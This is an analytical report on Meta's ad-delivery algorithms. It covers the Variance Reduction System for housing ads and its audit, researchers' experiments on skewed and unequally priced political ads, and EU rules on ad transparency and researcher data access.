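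That conclusion goes slightly beyond the evidence. The researchers acknowledge that equal spending does not guarantee equal impressions. They also planned to compare variance but reported results only for reach and cost, so the split campaigns may have reached more people partly because they allowed more variance.

Advertisers would also struggle to split the budget themselves, because Meta's rules do not let them choose a housing audience by gender, and few know the race of the people they target. Meta would have to do it for them, and the researchers suggest that it use the race estimates it already makes for the VRS. But Meta would then have to sort individual users by race, which it designed the VRS to avoid.

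### Who checks Meta's figures?

The settlement's official reviewer is Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and pays, with the Justice Department's consent. Every four months, Meta sends it data on each housing ad that received at least 300 impressions. The data include impressions by group for the ad and for its eligible audience, and the variance Meta calculated. Guidehouse applies the same formula and compares the results. The coverage figures in its October 2024 report matched Meta's exactly. This match rules out arithmetic errors, but it cannot show that Meta counted the impressions correctly.

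Guidehouse also tested the method behind the figures. It had no data on individual users, so it created an artificial dataset covering ten days of housing ads. It found that Meta's sampling of the eligible audience was consistent with random selection, but it identified features of the method that could make the results look better than they were. For example, the noise Meta adds for privacy can push a small group's count below zero. Meta then sets the count to zero, which may lower the measured variance of ads with few impressions.

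In the real data, some samples of the eligible audience were too small, and some impressions were missing because Meta did not know the user's sex or location. Guidehouse calculated that the two problems together could not have changed its verdict, because Meta had beaten its targets by more than the error these problems could have caused.

The US Department of Justice says Meta must "make available any information necessary to verify compliance". But Imana and colleagues write that Guidehouse has no access to Meta's internal data, runs no test ads and receives no information about costs. It could therefore confirm that Meta met every target without noticing that ads had become more expensive or reached fewer people. The department's page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five Guidehouse reports, the latest from October 2024.

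Daniel Kahn Gillmor, a technologist at the American Civil Liberties Union, told the journalist John Albert that the first report, from June 2023, was "an overly technical report that still doesn't answer all the important technical questions". According to Albert's article *Don't count on Meta's new AI system to solve discriminatory ads*, Gillmor objected that Guidehouse had reviewed spreadsheets supplied by Meta. The spreadsheets did not show how many ads had far more than 1,000 impressions, or how many users had no known gender or race. "They should at least document how big their blind spot is," he said. Guidehouse's 2024 analysis of missing impressions partly addresses this objection, though it still relies on Meta's data.

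Meta answered Albert's questions only by pointing to what it had already published, and Guidehouse declined to comment, citing client confidentiality. In Meta's public account, Austin cites the reviewer's findings as proof that the VRS meets the agreed standards. He also says the industry has not settled on an approach to fairness and that Meta "cannot wait for consensus". That is a reasonable defense of starting with an imperfect system, but it does not explain why outsiders cannot see more of the data.

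Muhammad Ali, the first author of the 2019 study, told Albert that "from an engineering standpoint, it's very commendable what they built," but called the VRS a "weird, complex system to fix one tiny, particular issue". He doubted that Meta could easily use it in other countries, because it relies on US census data to estimate race. In India, he said, no comparable dataset would let Meta estimate a person's caste from a surname. Sapiezynski has not publicly endorsed or disputed Ali's view.

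In Upturn's June 2025 guide, Ebadolahi argues that a fair system should cover every important economic opportunity, including education, insurance and health care, and every trait the law protects. Brody (2025), in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, also criticizes the VRS for leaving out some kinds of ads. He formerly led the legal team that developed a lawsuit against Meta over education ads. The VRS may cover more kinds of ads now than it did at the time of the settlement, because Meta planned to extend it to insurance and other financial products from January 2025.

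Ebadolahi also wants platforms to measure reach, treat large and small campaigns alike, avoid leveling down and keep any extra cost to advertisers as low as possible. Her guide finds that the VRS falls short. She based that finding on the evaluation by Imana and colleagues, and Imana and Korolova gave her feedback, so it is not a second, independent test.

Two of her standards go beyond who sees an ad today. First, a platform should not base its goal on its own past ad delivery. The eligible ratio does so because it weights people by the number of ads Meta has recently shown them, so if Meta has shown one group fewer ads, that group's target is lower too. Second, advertisers, as well as auditors, should be able to measure the result. Meta does not currently tell a landlord how the VRS changed the bids for an ad or how much those changes cost.

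## What access and what laws has Sapiezynski asked for?

On July 11, 2022, three weeks after the US government announced its settlement with Meta, Sapiezynski testified before two committees of the European Parliament. The European Union was drafting its first rules for online political ads. According to *Political advertising*, the Parliament's summary of the hearing, other witnesses concentrated on data and targeting. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel laureate, wanted the law to define what data companies may store and use. Karen Kornbluh of the German Marshall Fund described the case for banning targeted political ads. Sapiezynski argued that the law also had to cover ad delivery.

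Sapiezynski said that a law restricting only ad targeting would give platforms "even more power to make non-transparent delivery decisions" and would not guarantee that users were better off, according to Northeastern University's account of the hearing. He asked for legislation that recognizes the separate roles of advertisers and platforms, and that forces platforms to give users, journalists and researchers the information they need to hold both accountable.

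Sapiezynski and his colleagues doubted that ads would reach a broad public even with limits on narrow targeting, and they had run an experiment to test this. Many people at the time saw targeting as the main problem. In 2019 Ellen Weintraub, who chaired the US Federal Election Commission, called for such limits so that "a broad public can hear the speech and respond", and Google introduced similar ones soon afterward.

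### The Sanders and Trump ads

For that experiment, described in *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues spent about $13,700 on Facebook ads for the presidential candidates Bernie Sanders, a Democrat, and Donald Trump, a Republican. Most were copies of the campaigns' own ads. For comparison, the team also ran a neutral ad that encouraged people to vote. As in the team's study of job and housing ads, the competing ads ran at the same time with the same budgets and target audiences.

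Facebook does not tell advertisers which party an ad's viewers support, so the researchers again used location to infer it. They uploaded a list of registered Democrats from one part of North Carolina and a list of registered Republicans from another, then repeated the test with the parties swapped. Democrats made up 47% of the audience for the neutral ad, about 69% for the Sanders ad and 39% for the Trump ad.

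The team then targeted people whom Facebook had labeled as likely to engage with liberal or conservative content. All of these tests showed a skew, which tended to be smaller for larger target audiences. Tests using lists of campaign donors found no significant difference. This is surprising because donors are presumably among the most committed partisans. The researchers suggest that Facebook knew too little about the donors to predict their interests, but they did not test this.

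They also wanted to know whether a campaign could reach the other side if it tried. They chose liberal and conservative audiences of similar size in Michigan and Wisconsin and asked Facebook to reach as many different people as possible. They limited each person to seeing an ad once a week, so that Facebook would have to keep showing it to new people across the whole audience. Each ad had a daily budget of $100 per audience for seven days. The table shows the results for conservatives.

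| Ad | People reached on the first day | Price per 1,000 impressions on the first day | People reached in seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | 7,588 | $10.98 | 21,792 |
| Neutral | 6,584 | $12.65 | about 23,000 |
| Sanders | 4,772 | $15.39 | 17,964 |

Among liberals the pattern was reversed, and the Trump ad was the expensive one.

Sapiezynski told the Parliament that it could cost up to four times as much to reach voters who disagree with a message. That is the top of a range. Once two rival ads had reached the same number of people in an audience, the ad for the candidate that audience opposed cost two to four times as much to show. The gap in average prices was smaller among conservatives, where the Sanders ad cost about a fifth more per person over the week if both ads spent their full budgets. Prices climb steeply as any ad runs out of people who are cheap to reach, and the Trump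 ad reached that point sooner. Among liberals, however, Ali and colleagues report a final average of $21 per thousand people for the Sanders ad and over $40 for the Trump ad.

Another test shows that Facebook's predictions cause at least part of the gap. The team made three identical ads with an American flag and a call to register to vote. Anyone who clicked went to a government page about voting. But when Facebook's software inspected the links, the team's server sent it a page from the Trump campaign, a page from the Sanders campaign or a neutral page. Users could not have reacted differently to ads that looked the same, but the audiences split along political lines. Reaching the less sympathetic audience cost up to 1.5 times as much.

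The researchers can draw conclusions only about their own ads, which came from accounts without the history of a real campaign. Their budgets were small, although they cite a study finding that 82% of political ads on Facebook cost less than $100. The experiment is weaker support for Sapiezynski's broader claim that the price gap harms democracy. It did not measure what people believed or how they voted, and the researchers cite other work in which exposure to opposing politicians made people more partisan. His complaint about fairness between candidates does not depend on these effects. He told the Parliament that in traditional media, reaching a voter costs the same whichever party is paying.

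### What the Ad Library leaves out

Facebook keeps a public archive of the political ads it runs, called the Ad Library. Sapiezynski said at the hearing that the archive showed what messages politicians were paying for and gave "a rough estimate" of who saw them by gender, age and state. It did not adequately show whom the advertiser had targeted or how Facebook then chose which of those people would see the ad.

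Without both facts, nobody can tell who is responsible for a skew. Suppose the Ad Library shows that 80% of the people who saw a party's ad were men. The party may have targeted men, or it may have targeted everyone and Facebook may have shown the ad mostly to men. Sapiezynski and his colleagues could tell these explanations apart only because they had bought the ads themselves and knew the targeting. In 2025 Meta described the Ad Library as a place where everyone can see information about targeting, which would address part of his complaint but not the part about ad delivery.

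Ali and colleagues made a longer list of requests in the 2019 paper. They wanted platforms to publish the targeting criteria, budget and objective of each political ad. They also wanted outsiders to be able to study how the auction works, how the platform estimates relevance and how it bids on an advertiser's behalf. And they suggested that platforms stop optimizing the delivery of political ads, or at least let advertisers turn the optimization off. They did not expect US law to require this. They thought the First Amendment would probably block direct control over how platforms deliver political ads, and that disclosure rules had the strongest legal basis.

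### The EU's law on political ads

In March 2024, the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising*, which defines "targeting techniques" and "ad-delivery techniques" separately and regulates both. Its preamble describes delivery algorithms as "currently opaque to individuals" and notes that their effects can differ from what the advertiser intended. This is very close to Sapiezynski's argument.

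It is unclear how much his testimony contributed. The draft already covered the "amplification" of ads before he spoke. The day after the hearing, according to the Advertising Information Group's *AIG Newsletter 25 July 2022* (2022), the center-right EPP group called for a clear separation between ad targeting and ad delivery. Members of Parliament had also discussed price differences at the hearing, but the final articles on targeting and delivery do not limit such differences.

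The regulation goes further than his call for information by restricting the predictions themselves. A platform may use personal data to target or deliver a political ad only if it collected the data from the person concerned and that person explicitly agreed to this use. Even then, it may not use sensitive data, such as political opinions or ethnic origin, to profile people. People who refuse must still be able to use the service, without political ads.

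Each ad must also carry a notice stating who paid for it, how much they paid and, where feasible, how many views it received. The notice must describe the groups targeted, the kinds of personal data used in delivery and any use of artificial intelligence. A public European archive is to keep these notices for seven years. Researchers, journalists, civil society groups, election observers and politicians can request the same information from the companies involved.

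These rules meet much of what Sapiezynski asked for, but they would not reveal the effect he measured. The regulation does not require a platform to report how an ad's actual audience differed from its target audience, or what the advertiser paid to reach each group. A researcher with every notice in the archive would still have to buy ads to find out that Sanders paid more than Trump to reach conservatives.

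Researchers in the EU can no longer do even that on Facebook. While the bill was under debate, Who Targets Me's *Facebook is trying to take the bias out of US housing ads* predicted that Facebook would respond with something like the VRS. Instead, Meta stopped carrying political, electoral and social issue ads in the EU on October 6, 2025, four days before the regulation applied in full.

Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) blames "unworkable requirements" and legal uncertainty. The company says it could have built a compliant product, but that the product would not have worked for advertisers or users, and regulators might still have rejected it. Candidates can still post for free. The regulation does not cover platforms that carry such posts without payment, so it does not govern how Facebook decides who sees them.

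Meta's withdrawal is a drawback of the law, especially for small campaigns that cannot afford television. But it is poor evidence against giving researchers access, because Meta complained specifically about the limits on targeting and delivery and did not mention requests from researchers or journalists in its statement.

### Access under the Digital Services Act

The political advertising law does not cover job and housing ads. The main European source of access for those ads is the Digital Services Act, a broader law on online platforms. Neither Northeastern's account of Sapiezynski's testimony nor the Parliament's mentions this act, so he is not known to have compared his requests with it.

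The act requires the largest platforms to keep every ad in a searchable public archive for a year after it last appeared. Each entry must show the ad, who paid for it, when it ran, the main targeting criteria and how many people it reached. These entries cover the advertiser's choices reasonably well but don't show how the platform chose among the people targeted.

Article 40 of the act gives researchers two further routes to data. One covers public data, which Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* defines as information visible on the platform, such as the number of likes or comments on a post. The other covers data that only the company holds. To get it, researchers apply to a national regulator, Ireland's in Meta's case, and must show that they need the data to study risks such as discrimination or harm to elections. They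 must also be independent of commercial interests and able to keep the data secure.

The second route matters more for ad delivery, because it could in principle give access to the records that Sapiezynski has had to work without. Its detailed rules took effect only on October 29, 2025, according to Politis' *Commission Warns Of Possible DSA Sanctions After Findings On Meta And TikTok*. Only approved researchers can use it, whereas Sapiezynski also asked for information for journalists and users.

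Meta's record on the first route is not encouraging. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were denying researchers adequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). It was concerned that burdensome procedures often left researchers with partial or unreliable data (SCL, *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Both companies disputed the findings (Tar, *TikTok, Meta question EU findings of DSA breaches over researchers, user appeals*, 2025).

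The dispute over access appears to be unresolved. On November 30, 2026, the European Commission accepted binding commitments from Meta on two other matters in the same case: how users report illegal content and how they appeal against moderation decisions. The announcement, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, does not mention researchers. A new preliminary finding against Meta followed on December 3, but it concerns scam ads.

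The act also requires an annual audit of each large platform, by a firm that the platform chooses and pays. Albert warned in 2023 that this could lead to "audit-washing", because auditors want to keep lucrative clients and, until regulators set standards, the platforms write the benchmarks. He argued that official audits cannot replace "adversarial" ones, which are done by people whom no platform pays. His examples are audits that use test accounts imitating ordinary users, or data that real users choose to donate. He wrote that Meta has shut down such projects.

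The act gives paid auditors access to internal data and staff that no outsider can demand. But Guidehouse's reviews of the VRS suggest that this access may not be enough, because they left out the cost of ads.

### Outside tests as legal evidence

On February 18, 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, an equality body, ruled on the basis of independent tests that Meta's Irish company discriminates indirectly by gender when it shows job ads to Dutch Facebook users. Global Witness, a campaign group, and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organization, brought the complaint.

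Their law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, explains that Global Witness's research into the ad algorithm was enough to create a presumption of discrimination. Meta then had to disprove it and failed. The institute also held that Meta has a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and take steps against it.

This way of dividing the burden of proof suits ad delivery. Outsiders can show that an audience is skewed, but they can rarely show exactly why, because the company holds the data needed to settle the question. If the company must answer a credible test, it no longer benefits from keeping that data secret. But the institute's rulings are not binding, so this one carries less weight than a court judgment. Later in 2025, France's equality body, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion about Facebook's job ads, also after a complaint involving Global Witness. It too can only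 recommend changes.

Both cases rest on equality law, not the Digital Services Act. A June 2022 critique on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog (2022) called the act's provisions on discriminatory ads "largely symbolic" and existing EU discrimination law also inadequate. The Dutch ruling suggests that the critique was too pessimistic about discrimination law, at least for gender and job ads.

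### The case against wider access

Privacy is the most serious objection, and past research supports it. Facebook used to tell advertisers how many people on an uploaded list matched real accounts. Researchers showed that such figures could leak private information about individuals, and Facebook withdrew them. Sapiezynski has also worked on privacy. Northeastern University reports that findings by him and his colleagues on Facebook's use of personal data without consent became part of the company's $5 billion settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission.

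Much of what he asks for does not require access to individual users' records. Percentages for large groups would show whether an ad's actual audience differed from its target audience, and Meta could add random noise to them, as it does for the VRS. Political leaning is harder to report because a platform would have to infer its users' politics, which is the kind of profiling the EU has restricted. Volunteers who donate their data could supply some of this information, though they may not resemble other users.

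Trade secrets are a stronger reason to withhold the workings of the auction than its results. A rival could learn something from Meta's bidding formula, but much less from the share of women who saw an ad for truck drivers. So Ali and colleagues' request for insight into the algorithms is harder to grant than Sapiezynski's request to the Parliament. As a compromise, the EU's Digital Services Act lets a platform ask the regulator to change a data request that would expose trade secrets, and the EU's political advertising law lets companies report the amounts paid as ranges.

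Under the political advertising law, companies may refuse excessive requests and charge a fee when an answer is expensive to prepare, but the fee cannot exceed their administrative costs, and they must prove that an exception applies. Meta should be able to manage the expense of reporting on ad delivery, since it has already compiled such figures on US housing ads for Guidehouse.
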